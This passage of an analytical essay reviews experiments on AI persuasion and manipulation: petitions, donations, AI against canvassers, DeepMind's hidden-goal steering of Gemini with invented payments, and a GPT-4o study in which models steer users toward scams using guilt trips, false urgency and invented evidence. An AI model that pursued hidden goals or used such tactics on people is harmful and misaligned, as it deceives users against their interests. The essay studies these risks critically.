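A better test would be a 2×2 experiment in which half of each conversation group saw the real form and the other half said whether they would complete it. With about 8,000 people in four equal groups, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a hypothetical bias of about six percentage points in the treatment effect. Either petition experiment had enough participants for this design. A bias that size would be substantial next to effects of 12.8 and 19.7 points, but researchers could easily miss a smaller one.

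Asking different participants the hypothetical question would take very little extra work. It would also be more informative than asking the same people both questions, because someone who has just said they would sign may then sign the real petition to be consistent.

### Choices on a screen after talking to an avatar

In a more recent paper, *Whale You Go Green?*, Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026) also claim effects on behavior, but they didn't measure a real action. To test whether AI characters could encourage environmentally friendly choices, they randomly assigned 576 Americans to a text chatbot, no conversation, or a spoken conversation with one of four animated avatars: a beluga whale, Greta Thunberg, the actor Emma Watson or an unnamed woman.

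Before and after the conversation, participants chose between low-packaging and higher-packaging versions of fruit, shampoo, snacks and soap. Nobody bought or received anything, so these were hypothetical choices. People who talked to an avatar chose between 0.40 and 0.61 more low-packaging products out of four than people who had no conversation, after adjusting for their earlier choices and other characteristics. The text chatbot had almost no effect, with a confidence interval from −0.28 to 0.28.

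Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn argue that choosing between concrete products tells us more about behavior than a general attitude does, citing earlier research in which simulated choices closely matched real ones. But their participants had just spent at least five minutes talking about packaging and sustainability, so it was fairly obvious which answer the researchers wanted. Participants also spent no money, and because the two versions had the same price, choosing the one with less packaging wouldn't have cost more even in a real shop. People who had no conversation also chose 0.57 more low-packaging products the second time, which suggests that the task itself drew attention to packaging. Comparing randomly assigned groups removes this shared increase, but not any stronger demand effect among people who had talked to an avatar.

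Participants also said what percentage of a study bonus they would donate to a climate cause and how willing they were to share climate information. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn describe both as measures of stated willingness. Neither measure changed significantly in any group, and the estimated effects on the pledged percentage ranged from −2.3 to +1.4 points.

Two months later, 287 participants returned and repeated the shopping task. Only those assigned to the beluga whale avatar chose significantly more low-packaging products than the group with no conversation (a difference of 0.66). Some had talked to their avatar again in the meantime, so this isn't evidence that the effect of a single conversation lasts two months. People's earlier intentions predicted their later habits, such as how much meat they ate, but those habits were also self-reported.

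The experiment therefore can't confirm or contradict the petition results on real actions. But the avatars changed product choices and not pledges, which shows that effects can differ between outcomes even when none has real stakes. This is probably because the conversations were about packaging and not about giving money. Ratings and signatures in the petition experiments also differed in more than their stakes. A rating measures whether someone thinks a petition is right, and a signature depends on whether they want to act on it now, so some of the difference might have remained even if the signatures had been hypothetical.

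## Donations from a study bonus

Unlike signing a petition, which requires a name and an email address, donating from a study bonus costs participants money, because they keep whatever they don't give to the charity. With a £1 bonus, each percentage point of the average donation is worth a penny per person.

### Giving up money or directing it

In some tasks, participants can't keep the money. In the second petition experiment, for instance, they only decided where to send 25p. If a chatbot could redirect money like this, it would matter a great deal to the charities, but it wouldn't show that the chatbot could get people to give away their own money.

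*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two experiments in the United States, with 658 and 642 participants. Participants saw six short social media posts, each asking for donations to a different cancer charity. GPT-4.5 wrote three of the posts and people wrote the other three. Participants then divided a 10-cent bonus between themselves and the six charities. The posts were made up for the study, but the charities were real, and participants learned afterwards that the researchers would carry out their decisions.

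In the first experiment, the human writers were 16 students and graduates with training in behavioral science. The average participant gave about 4.3 cents to the charities with AI-written posts and 3.8 cents to those with human-written ones, and kept the remaining 1.9 cents. In the second experiment, the writers were 164 members of the public, who competed for $10 prizes by trying to raise the most money. The AI-written posts were reused from the first experiment. The charities with those posts received 4.0 cents, and those with human-written posts received 3.2 cents.

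Participants could have kept all 10 cents, so their donations were sacrifices, though tiny ones. But the comparison between AI and human writers largely measures how people divided their donations. Everyone saw both kinds of post on the same page, so someone who had already decided to give 8 cents could give more of it to the charities with better posts. Among people who gave something, Caffier and colleagues found that the AI-written posts received 53% of the donated money in the first experiment and 55% in the second. Those shares don't measure whether the AI-written posts increased total giving.

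To find out whether AI-written appeals raise more money overall, researchers would have to show some people only AI-written appeals and others only human-written ones. They would also need a group that saw no appeals to test whether the appeals increased giving at all.

### AI against professional fundraisers

The fourth study in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* randomly assigned people to a text conversation with Claude Opus 4.6, a text conversation with one of 18 professional canvassers, or a chat with an AI about a neutral topic. Participants could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Nobody told them whether their partner was a human or an AI.

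The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The researchers paid them £140 an hour and offered prizes of up to £1,000 to the most persuasive. They told the AI to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve. Of the 2,888 people in the analysis, 1,528 talked to the persuasive AI, 1,019 to a canvasser and 341 to the neutral AI.

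| Comparison | Difference in share of bonus donated | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI and neutral chat | +21.3 points | 16.6 to 26.0 |
| Canvassers and neutral chat | +6.6 points | 1.5 to 11.6 |
| AI and canvassers | +14.7 points | 11.3 to 18.1 |

The AI raised about 21p more per person than a neutral conversation, and the canvassers raised about 7p more. The paper describes the AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. That ratio is much less certain than the 14.7-point difference, because the estimate of the canvassers' effect is imprecise. A rough calculation from the published intervals gives a ratio between about 2 and 12.

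The AI increased the share of people who donated by 6.0 percentage points compared with the canvassers, and donors in the AI group gave an average of 12.9 percentage points more of their £1 bonus. Most of the AI's lead came from these larger gifts. Even if every additional donor had given the whole £1, they would have raised the average across all participants by only 6p.

Participants also rated how much their partner had used each of the seven individual strategies from the second petition experiment. The AI scored higher than the canvassers on all seven, although its instructions were to use only one, providing information about impact. Its lead on that strategy (10.3 points) was smaller than its lead on helping people plan how to give (15.0) and on drawing them into commitments (12.6). As the paper acknowledges, people who felt convinced may have rated everything about the conversation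 more highly. Ratings like these are therefore poor evidence of which tactics a chatbot used, or whether any of them were manipulative.

About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants a new £1 bonus and the same choice. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second donation. The AI's lead over the canvassers was 1.4 points (confidence interval −2.2 to 5.0), down from 14.7 originally. The researchers hadn't preregistered this follow-up, but it suggests that the AI changed a single decision more than it changed people's general willingness to give to Save the Children.

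It is tempting to treat the first result as a small-scale model of what AI could do with much larger sums. That argument depends on four premises:

- Participants sacrificed money that they regarded as their own.
- They gave more because of the AI's influence, and not to please the researchers.
- The AI would have a similar effect on larger sums.
- Giving in a study predicts giving elsewhere.

There is fairly good evidence that the AI influenced people, but much weaker evidence that its effect would carry over to larger sums or to giving outside a study.

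### Windfall money

The researchers provided the £1, and people may be more willing to donate money they have just received than money from their own bank account. In *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field*, Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023) found a large difference of this kind among students in Barcelona. Students who were given €5 donated an average of €2.24 to a medical charity, and 15% gave nothing. Students who earned the €5 by typing 17 sequences of characters into a computer donated an average of €1.34, and 47% gave nothing.

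Those students took part in separate experiments, and the researchers did not randomly assign them to earned or unearned money, so other differences could explain some of the gap. But Umer, Kurosaki and Iwasaki (2022) reached the same conclusion in *Unearned endowment and charity recipient lead to higher donations*, a meta-analysis of dictator games.

The comparison group had the same windfall, so any generosity it added equally to both groups cancels out of the AI's 21.3-point effect. The windfall distorts the effect only if it is easier or harder for a chatbot to persuade people to give away a windfall than money they earned.

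Persuading people to donate a windfall could be easier than persuading them to donate money they earned, because people feel less entitled to keep money they haven't worked for. But a windfall could also hide some of a chatbot's influence. If most people would give away half of it without any persuasion, the chatbot has less room to increase donations. Wang and Navarro-Martinez didn't try to persuade anyone, so their results can't show which of these is more likely.

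The £1 was also worth about five minutes' work to participants, whose usual pay was about £12 an hour. Some may have felt they had earned it, since they had just spent about ten minutes in a conversation for the study. It is therefore reasonable to call the donation a sacrifice, but people might have been more careful with their own savings. Researchers could test this by having half the participants earn the bonus in a tedious task before the conversation.

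### The wish to please

A demand effect is a change in behavior that comes from guessing what the researchers want. In *Do People Behave in Experiments as in the Field?*, Benz and Meier (2008) write that people who are ungenerous elsewhere might donate in an experiment because they think they are supposed to, or because they want to please the experimenter.

Comparing donations with those in the neutral chat group removes only the part of this that all the groups share. People in the AI and canvasser groups had just finished a long conversation about giving to the charity, so they had a much better idea of what the researchers might be hoping for. If that led them to give an extra 5p, the 5p would count as part of the persuader's effect.

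The canvassers are a good check on this problem because their conversations made the purpose of the study about as obvious as the AI's did. They raised giving by 6.6 points compared with the neutral chat, which includes both their persuasion and any additional wish to please. Unless the canvassers put people off donating, the wish to please probably accounts for at most 6.6 of the AI's 21.3 points, or 11.6 if the canvassers' true effect is at the top of its confidence interval. The 14.7-point gap between the AI and the canvassers is harder to explain by a wish to please.

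That reasoning assumes that participants in both groups wanted to please the researchers about equally. The AI may have pushed more openly for a donation, which would have made the researchers' aim clearer. Participants did rate it higher for seeking commitments, although they also rated it higher for everything else.

With real money, participants also have to give up some of their bonus to please the researchers, whereas they can raise a rating from 60 to 80 for free. But an extra 20p is little to pay to avoid looking mean.

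*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* also replies that effects lasting for months are hard to explain as people telling researchers what they want to hear. This is a reasonable defense of the paper's results on policy attitudes, although the AI's effect on them shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. It doesn't help with donations, where there was no detectable effect at the follow-up. The effect's disappearance isn't evidence of a demand effect either, because genuine enthusiasm for a charity can fade in four months, and some people may have felt they had already done their part.

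Wanting to please the researchers is also different from wanting to please the persuader. Someone may donate because it feels rude to refuse a friendly partner who has spent ten minutes explaining the cause. This social pressure is real influence, and fundraisers can use it outside studies too. An experiment on manipulation should count it, while trying to remove the pressure that comes from being in an experiment.

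Researchers could separate them by collecting the donations in a setting that seems unrelated to the study. Wang and Navarro-Martinez did something similar in a study that didn't involve AI. They paid students €15 in notes and small coins at the end of a session, then had an assistant with a collection bucket approach the students as they crossed a square outside.

### Larger sums

The canvasser paper describes its £1 donation as low-stakes and says that AI's persuasiveness might differ for other outcomes, such as large or recurring donations. £1 is also small by ordinary fundraising standards. AppcoUK's 22,583 donors to Save the Children gave an average of about £36.50 each.

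Research on the dictator game suggests that people become slightly less generous as the sum grows. *Stake size effects in ultimatum game and dictator game offers* (2019), a meta-analysis, found that higher stakes reduced giving by 0.15 standard deviations. If the share that people give has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, giving fell by about 4.5 points. The reduction depended strongly on how much the stakes differed, which makes it hard to extrapolate from £1 to a person's savings.

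These results show how much people give, not how much a conversation changes what they give. Someone might give the same share of £1 and £100 when left alone but be much harder to persuade when £100 is at stake, because the larger sum is worth thinking about. The first petition experiment varied the bonus from 50p to £4, but the experiment was too small to determine reliably whether the AI's effect depended on the amount.

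A modest extrapolation is reasonable, because there is no sign in dictator-game research of a point at which generosity drops sharply. If people are only slightly less generous with £10 than with £1, a chatbot that raises donations from a £1 bonus would probably also raise them from a £10 bonus. But applying the same 21.3 points to £1,000 would imply that a short text conversation could raise an additional £213 per person, and experiments with £1 can't support that prediction.

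Maier and colleagues found no detectable effect of AI advice on donations from a £97 prize. This may not show that influence fades as stakes rise, because the AI was acting as an adviser and mostly went along with what people already wanted. It affirmed the person's plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When it suggested an amount to donate, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Yet when the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. An AI that had pressed people to donate everything might have had a very different effect.

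The stakes were also lower than £97, because the money was a lottery prize and people who didn't win gave up nothing. If there was one winner among the 423 decision-makers, promising £30 had an expected cost of about 7p, less than giving 10p of a guaranteed £1 bonus. People may have decided as if they had already won, but the experiment can't show whether they did.

### Giving outside the study

Even if people would respond to an AI the same way with £100 as with £1, they might behave differently when they aren't in a study. Two lines of research have compared the same people's giving inside and outside experiments, and they found rather different results.

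When students at the University of Zurich renew their registration each semester, they can add 7 Swiss francs for a fund that lends money to students in difficulty, 5 francs for a fund that supports foreign students, or both. Benz and Meier gave 99 students 12 francs in class and let them donate any part of it to the same two funds. Another 83 students received 18 francs, which they could give to two other charities. The students didn't know that the researchers would match their choices in class with their registration records.

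Donations in class to the two university funds correlated at .28 with the students' donations over the previous four semesters and at .40 with those over the next four. For the other charities, the correlations were .26 and .25. Students who gave more in the experiment therefore tended to give more outside it, but the relationship was modest.

Students who had not donated at registration in any of the previous four semesters gave about 65% of their money in class when it went to the university funds, and about 50% when it went to other charities. These averages are imprecise because there were only about 11 such students in one experiment and 7 in the other. The two situations also differed, because students could give any amount in class but only fixed sums at registration. Still, a researcher who saw only the experiment would have thought some of these students generous, even though they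 had given nothing at registration.

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015), in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, found a much weaker connection. They recruited 363 people to play a series of games about sharing, trust and cooperation. On another day, as each participant left the laboratory, the researchers had an assistant ask for one of five things: help carrying boxes, use of the participant's phone, or a donation to a children's charity, an environmental charity or the laboratory itself.

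According to *Learning about pro social behaviours out of the lab*, LSE's summary of the published study, only one of the 40 correlations between games and real situations was statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about two at the usual 5% threshold, and none remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Wang and Navarro-Martinez report that Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez found an average correlation of .14 in a meta-analysis of earlier research.

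The 40 correlations are weaker evidence against donation measures than they look. Only 44 to 73 people faced each situation, so a single test could easily miss a correlation of .25, such as the one Benz and Meier found. The games also involved sharing money with other participants, not with a charity. How someone divides £10 with an anonymous student may have little to do with whether they lend a stranger their phone.

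Wang and Navarro-Martinez tested whether a giving task predicts real donations better when it more closely resembles the real situation. They ran four versions of the task, each more similar than the last to a charity collection that participants would encounter in a square a few days later.

| Task in the laboratory | Correlation with donation in the square |
| --- | --- |
| Unearned money, shared with another student | .21 |
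| Unearned money, given to a charity | About .18 |
| Earned money, given to a charity | About .58 |
| Earned money, given to a charity in person | .65 |

This is the best evidence that experiments can predict real giving. When participants gave from money they had earned and an assistant held a bucket, the laboratory task predicted donations in the square very well. But it did so by closely imitating that one situation. Making the task more like the collection in the square didn't make it better at predicting who would look into volunteering for a charity.

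In AI manipulation studies, a donation from a study bonus is most like the version with a correlation of only about .18, in which people use a computer to give unearned money to a charity. Students who gave nothing in the square had given an average of €1.96 out of €5 in that task.

Experimenters hope that games like the dictator game reflect charitable behavior. In *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025) looked at dictator-game papers in leading economics journals that connected the game with a real-world setting, and found that 28% mentioned charity. But they call the question of whether behavior in these games carries over to other settings "largely unresolved".

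As with intentions and actions, a correlation between giving in a study and giving outside it doesn't show that a conversation that raises one would raise the other. A chatbot could increase donations by 20% in both settings even if different people were generous in each, or have no effect outside the study even if the most generous participants were also the most generous donors elsewhere.

The AI's lead over the canvassers may hold outside the study better than the size of its effect, since both persuaders faced the same artificial conditions. But those conditions may have favored the AI. The canvassers had to type every message during the conversation and couldn't paste in prepared text, and professional fundraisers might do better in person or on the phone. A charity could measure the effect outside a study by randomly assigning its website visitors to a persuasive chatbot or an ordinary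 donation page and comparing how much of their own money each group gave.

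## Payments that participants only believe to be real

In the fundraising contest, Save the Children received the money that people gave up. In the Google DeepMind experiments, the researchers presented the payments as real but never made them. Ostensible payments like these let researchers study choices that seem costly to participants, even when real payments would be harmful or impractical.

### Nine experiments

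Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people, covering three domains (public policy, finance and health) in each of three countries (the UK, the US and India). The AI was Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from late 2025. In each domain, the researchers randomly assigned about a third of participants to each of three conditions:

- **Explicit steering:** a hidden prompt gave the model a goal, such as winning support for a policy, and told it to use specific manipulative tactics.
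- **Non-explicit steering:** the model had a hidden goal but no instruction to use those tactics, and the prompt told it not to deceive people or invent information.
- **Information cards:** participants turned over slanted cards and didn't talk to an AI.

Everyone then gave a final opinion and had two chances to act on it. One act cost no money, and the other appeared to.

| Domain | Act without a payment | Act with an apparent payment | What the researchers invented |
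| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public policy | Agreeing to sign an anonymous petition | Donating some or all of a bonus of £3, $3 or ₹180 | The non-profits |
| Finance | Asking to consult a financial adviser | Investing some or all of an extra £1, $1 or ₹60 | The funds and the market replay |
| Health | Asking to consult a health adviser | Giving up some or all of a bonus for a trial of a supplement | The supplements |

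In the policy experiments, participants believed that local non-profits were partners in the research. A British participant who favored high-speed rail could donate to Transit Forward, and one who opposed it could donate to Local Transit First. Neither group exists, and participants couldn't leave the browser window to look them up.

In finance, participants thought they were testing an investment platform. The researchers told them that a "Historical Market Replay" would double, return or halve any money they invested, but never ran the replay. In health, giving up 20% of the bonus appeared to buy a three-day trial, and each further 20% bought another day.

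### What people did

These rates come from the counts that Akbulut and colleagues published.

| Act | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering | Information cards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy: agreed to sign | 40.3% | 38.8% | 33.6% |
| Policy: donated | 14.7% | 14.6% | 12.1% |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 19.7% | 19.2% | 17.0% |
| Finance: invested | 62.3% | 59.9% | 52.1% |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 21.4% | 21.1% | 20.4% |
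| Health: paid for a trial | 11.0% | 9.9% | 9.7% |

In policy, both AI conditions significantly increased petition signing but not donations. In finance, both significantly increased investment but not requests for an adviser. In health, neither behavior changed significantly.

With non-explicit steering, the odds ratio was 1.25 for both signing and donating, so the data don't support the conclusion that the AI could win signatures on policy but not money. The Rasch model predicts equal odds ratios when a conversation strengthens a single attitude behind both acts. The donation result was not statistically significant because only 496 people donated across all three conditions, which makes the estimate less precise.

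Combining the two AI conditions gives a donation rate of 14.6%, compared with 12.1% for the cards. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 0.2 to 4.9 percentage points. Akbulut and colleagues did not report this analysis, and it is only suggestive because it was chosen after the results were known. But it is a good reason not to say that the AI had no effect on giving.

The donation rates also don't reflect how much people gave. Participants could donate in steps of 10%, but someone who gave up 30p counts the same as someone who gave up £3. In the contest with professional fundraisers, most of the AI's lead came from larger gifts, so comparing average donations here might show an effect that isn't visible in the number of donors.

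Asking for an adviser is an ambiguous outcome. Akbulut and colleagues treat it as a commitment to the investment strategy or supplement that the participant has just chosen. But talking to an independent professional is also a sensible precaution against bad advice, so a chatbot might exploit someone more effectively by discouraging it.

### Acting against the AI

The researchers matched the petition and the non-profit to each participant's final view. Suppose the AI argues for police use of facial recognition, and a participant ends the conversation opposed to it. The researchers then offer her a petition against facial recognition, and if she signs, she has acted against the AI's goal.

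Akbulut and colleagues define the outcome as signing a petition or donating to an organization that matches the goal of the AI or the cards. They don't explain how they counted participants who resisted the AI and signed a petition against its goal. Their totals include every participant, so they didn't drop these people. They must have counted each of these signatures either as a success for the AI or as if the participant hadn't signed.

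If the study counted every signature, whichever side it supported, the rise in signing shows that the AI made people more willing to act on whatever view they ended up with. Signatures from people who reacted against the chatbot would be counted as successful persuasion.

If only signatures on the AI's side counted, the AI would have gained most of its extra signatures by changing people's opinions, and fewer by making supporters more willing to act. Assuming that people who started neutral or on the persuader's side finished on that side, about 69% of card readers and 77% of people in the explicit steering condition finished there. Even if supporters in both groups were equally willing to act, signing would rise from 33.6% to about 37.7%, and donating from 12.1% to about 13.5%, which is more than half of each observed increase.

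In finance and health, the definitions don't include the AI's goal. Participants invested in their own final strategy or paid for the supplement they had chosen. If the AI had urged someone to choose the safer fund, but they put everything in the riskier one and then invested the bonus, they would still count towards the AI's effect on behavior.

### Was investing a bad bet?

The investment result is the clearest effect on a monetary act in the nine experiments, so it matters whether investing was against participants' interests. In the British and American versions, each £1 or $1 invested would become 2 if the chosen strategy gained more than 5%. It would stay at 1 if the strategy moved by 5% or less in either direction, and fall to 0.50 if it lost more than 5%. The expected gain on £1 is therefore:

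£1 × P(growth) − 50p × P(decline)

On average, investing beats keeping the money whenever growth is more than half as likely as decline. If those are the only two possibilities, investing breaks even when the chance of growth is one in three.

The fund descriptions made the bet look even better. Participants read that the safer fund might gain about 8% in a good year and lose about 2% in a bad one. By those figures, putting everything in the safer fund would double the bonus in a good year and return all of it in a bad one. The riskier fund might gain or lose 25% or more, which would double the bonus or halve it. If good and bad years were equally likely, £1 in the riskier fund would be worth £1.25 on average. Participants could put up to 13% in the riskier fund and still lose none of the bonus in a bad year, because the described loss would stay below 5%.

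Investing was a good bet on the terms participants saw, unless they strongly disliked risking 50p. The AI raised the share who invested by 8 to 10 percentage points. People can be manipulated into a choice that benefits them, but this result isn't evidence that the AI persuaded them to make a harmful one.

The AI was instructed to promote one fund over the other, and its effect on that choice was much larger. Among people who had initially favored the other fund, 65% moved most of their imaginary £1,000 to the promoted fund after explicit steering, compared with 35% after the cards. Investment of the bonus rose by only 10 points. The drop from 30 points to 10 isn't good evidence of hypothetical bias, because choosing between funds is a different decision from choosing whether to invest at all.

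The researchers also locked each person's strategy before mentioning the bonus. Someone who had put an imaginary £1,000 in the riskier fund and then changed their mind could keep the £1 but couldn't move it to the safer fund. A better comparison would ask one random group to divide an imaginary £1 between the two funds and another to divide £1 they believed was real.

Akbulut and colleagues suggest that talking to the AI may have helped people engage more deeply with the technical details than reading cards did. If so, some of the extra investment could reflect better understanding. The researchers required a quiz on the payoffs, but they could also have asked participants why they invested.

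### Comparisons with the cards

In policy, people in the comparison condition read six arguments for one side. In finance, they read three points in favor of one fund and three against the other. In health, they read three favorable reviews of one supplement and three critical reviews of its rival.

The 12.1% donation rate among card readers therefore can't be used to estimate how many people would donate without any persuasion. If, hypothetically, the cards had raised donations from 8% to 12%, the AI's full effect would be nearly 7 points instead of less than 3.

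This matters most in health, where the cards worked unusually well. Among card readers who began neutral or leaning towards the promoted supplement, 58% moved at least halfway from their starting rating to complete preference for one supplement, compared with 17% in the equivalent finance group. Participants also rated the health chatbot's knowledge at about 3 out of 5, compared with more than 4 for the policy chatbot, and found it more repetitive. The lack of an effect on supplement purchases may reflect strong cards and a weak chatbot, so it is little reassurance about health advice from AI.

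The model pursued a hidden goal in both AI conditions, but was explicitly instructed to use manipulative tactics in only one. In policy conversations, a language model judge found at least one such tactic in 30.3% of responses with that instruction and 8.8% without it. The instruction made little or no difference to how many people donated. The share was almost exactly the same in both conditions, and the confidence interval for the difference is about 3 percentage points either way. Akbulut and colleagues also found no significant association between individual tactics and either act.

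The comparisons between countries are harder to use. Participants in India were more likely to make both kinds of commitment in policy and health, although fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that findings about manipulation may not carry over from one region to another. That may be true, but these tests combined people from all three conditions, including the cards, so they show only that people in India acted more often overall. Testing whether the AI influenced them more would require comparing its effect in each country.

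### Believing in the payment

An ostensible payment should work like a real one for people who believe in it, because someone who expects to lose £1 has the same reasons to keep it either way. How much disbelief matters depends on how common it is. Suppose that a share q of people believe in the payment and the rest treat it as imaginary, and that q is the same in the AI and comparison groups. The experiment then measures:

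β + (1 − q)γ

As before, β is the AI's effect with real stakes, and γ is the hypothetical bias in that effect. If a chatbot raises real donations by 10p and hypothetical ones by 20p, β and γ are both 10p. If 80% of participants believe the payment is real and the rest treat it as hypothetical, the measured effect is 12p, so this modest amount of disbelief inflates the result by only 2p.

Suspicion about the payment is a bigger problem when the conversation itself causes it. A participant who has spent five turns with a chatbot that keeps praising one policy may find it odd to be asked for a donation to the same cause. Suppose everyone would give 30p more of an imaginary bonus than of a real one. If equal shares of both groups doubted the payment, this overstatement would cancel out when researchers compared them. But if 20% of the AI group and 10% of the card readers doubt it, the overstatement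 adds 6p to the AI group's average and only 3p to the card readers', so the AI's influence appears 3p larger than it is.

Disbelief can increase or reduce giving, depending on what people doubt. Someone who suspects that the researchers will pay the full bonus anyway can donate without losing money, but someone who expects to lose the money and doubts that the non-profit exists has little reason to donate. Similarly, a participant who thinks the market replay is rigged will probably not invest. Researchers can't correct for disbelief without knowing which of these doubts people had.

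Akbulut and colleagues list end-of-study questions about AI, financial knowledge, attitudes to risk and health, but none about whether participants believed the payment was real. The compulsory quiz on the investment rules doesn't test this belief, because someone can understand how a replay is supposed to work and still doubt that it will happen. Preventing participants from looking up the non-profits kept them from discovering the truth, but may have made some wonder why they couldn't check. The researchers could have asked about these doubts between the final decision and the debriefing.

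An ostensible payment is easiest to justify for the supplements. One of the invented products, for inflammation, had unknown side effects, and it would be wrong to let a manipulative chatbot persuade people to take something like that. This defense is weaker for the donations and investments. The 496 donors were giving up money from a guaranteed bonus, so passing it on to real organizations would have added almost nothing to the cost. Paying out the investments honestly would have cost at most an extra £1 or $1 for each of the 1,930 investors, and less in India. Google might not want to fund political campaigns, but Hackenburg and colleagues used real organizations in their petition experiments.

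### The rule against deception

Wilson (2014), in *The meaning of deceive in experimental economic science*, describes two principles that set experimental economics apart from other social sciences. Economists pay participants according to their decisions, and they don't deceive them. Wilson explains that economists follow the second principle because they want a reputation for telling the truth, not because they morally object to dishonesty. They want participants to respond to the money instead of trying to guess the researchers' intentions. The two principles depend on each other because a payment can't motivate participants who don't believe it is real.

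Laboratories share this reputation, so people deceived by one may stop trusting the instructions of another. The problem could be especially serious for research on AI persuasion because so many studies recruit from the same online platforms. The DeepMind debriefing told participants that the organizations and payments weren't real, which gives them good reason to doubt a real donation in a later study. Maier and colleagues may have avoided some of this doubt by assuring participants in their lottery study that it involved no deception.

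Defenders of deception reply that there is little evidence of such damage, but Ortmann and Hertwig (2002) systematically reviewed psychology research and concluded that this claim relied on a selective sample of the evidence. They found that being deceived makes people suspicious, and that this suspicion probably affects the decisions of a non-negligible number of them. In *To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, Jamison, Karlan and Schechter (2008) deceived some participants in one study, told them so, and then observed them in another. The deceived participants behaved differently in the second study.

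Psychologists tolerate deception partly because it allows tighter control over an experiment and a wider choice of methods, as the Psychonomic Society's *To Deceive or Not to Deceive* explains. Participants who know that a study is about manipulation may be on their guard, so researchers often can't test their natural reactions without hiding something. But hiding the purpose of a conversation doesn't require lying about payments. A researcher can keep the chatbot's goal secret until the debriefing and still send every donation where participants think it is going.

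The economists' rule may also protect less trust than they hope. Evidence Base's *To Deceive or Not to Deceive* reports a survey in which fewer than 20% of students knew that their economics laboratory had a policy against deception. Students who don't know about the rule can't be trusting the instructions because of it. Most said they would probably come back even if researchers deceived them, but that is only a stated intention, and they might return for the money while doubting what they read.

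This evidence makes disbelief a plausible problem, but it doesn't show how many participants doubted the DeepMind payments. It would be equally unreasonable to dismiss the results as hypothetical and to treat them as if the money had been real.

### Use in Google's safety reports

Google uses measures of this kind to decide whether its models are dangerous. Its safety framework sets "critical capability levels", thresholds at which a model could cause severe harm without extra precautions. A model reaches the threshold for manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" enough that it could reasonably be expected to add to severe harm.

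Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a test with 610 British participants recruited on Prolific. Of these, 421 were in a condition where the AI was instructed to persuade and could use manipulative tactics, and the other 189 read cards. The researchers measured changes in belief, willingness to sign a petition on the topic, and willingness to donate to a relevant cause. They did not measure investment or health choices, although the larger study later found that results in one domain don't predict results in another.

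Gemini 3 Pro was significantly more effective than the cards on most measures. It wasn't significantly more effective than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google DeepMind concluded that it hadn't reached the threshold.

A test of this size can detect only large effects on donations. If people gave at about the same rates as in the larger study, it would have an 80% chance of detecting an increase of about eight percentage points over the cards, but the increase in the larger study was less than three. Even with 421 people per model, the donation rates for two models would have to differ by about seven points for the same chance of detection. Finding no significant difference between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro is therefore weak evidence that the newer model is no better at getting people to give money.

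A bigger problem is that a change in donations to a campaign group, made from a bonus of a few pounds, is weak evidence of whether a model could cause severe harm. It could still serve as an early warning, since a model that suddenly doubled donations would deserve closer study. But a small effect on donations doesn't rule out a large effect on someone who trusts the model and has talked to it for months.

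Google still assesses harmful manipulation separately. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists it as a misuse risk alongside cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. The report's assessment of whether the model reaches the threshold takes about 11 pages, while the Gemini 3 Pro report covered the whole subject in about three.

King (2026) announced the nine experiments in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* and writes that they form the foundation for how Google tests its models. King describes the materials as a toolkit for measuring manipulation "in the real world" but cautions that behavior in the experiments doesn't necessarily predict behavior outside them. The evidence supports this caution better than it supports the description. King adds that Google is exploring how to test manipulation ethically where more is at stake, such as in conversations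 about deeply held personal beliefs.

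## Harm: what hypothetical and real choices can each show

An experiment on harmful manipulation needs to show that an AI moved people against their own interests, and few of the outcomes researchers record can show that. Someone who gives £1 to Save the Children hasn't necessarily made a mistake, and investing the bonus in the Google DeepMind study was a good bet on the terms participants saw. Sending one's savings to a fraudster would be much stronger evidence of harm, but the more harmful an act is, the less an ethical study can allow it to happen.

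Researchers can make the potential harm serious or the choice real, but rarely both. One recent experiment included apparent scams among its options, but participants' choices had no real consequences. In another, participants believed their choice was real, but the worst outcome was receiving an ebook they didn't much want.

### Bad options with no consequences

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, asked 233 people to take the place of an imaginary user facing three decisions. In one scenario, the user wants a fitness tracker for at most $150. Participants rated four options from 1 to 10, discussed them with an AI for at least ten turns, and rated them again. The researchers had written one option to suit the user best and three to be harmful.

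About half the participants dealt with purchases: the fitness tracker, a weight-loss supplement and a clothes shop. The harmful options were a product with signs of a scam, a product over the user's budget, and a cheap product with a costly subscription. The other participants dealt with emotional problems: poor self-image, a quarrel with a friend and a critical boss. Here the best option was to tackle the problem constructively, and the harmful options were to avoid it, vent or blame oneself.

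The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three versions of GPT-4o:

- **Neutral:** its instructions were to help find the most suitable option.
- **Manipulative:** its instructions were to steer the participant away from the best option and towards a particular harmful one, while appearing neutral.
- **Manipulative with tactics:** it had the same goal and a list of eleven tactics, including guilt trips, false urgency and invented evidence.

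Sabour and colleagues treated each participant's highest-rated option as their choice. They counted a harmful shift when someone moved from the best option to a harmful one, or from one harmful option to another.

| Decisions | Result | Neutral | Manipulative | Manipulative with tactics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purchases | Harmful shift | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases | Shift to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
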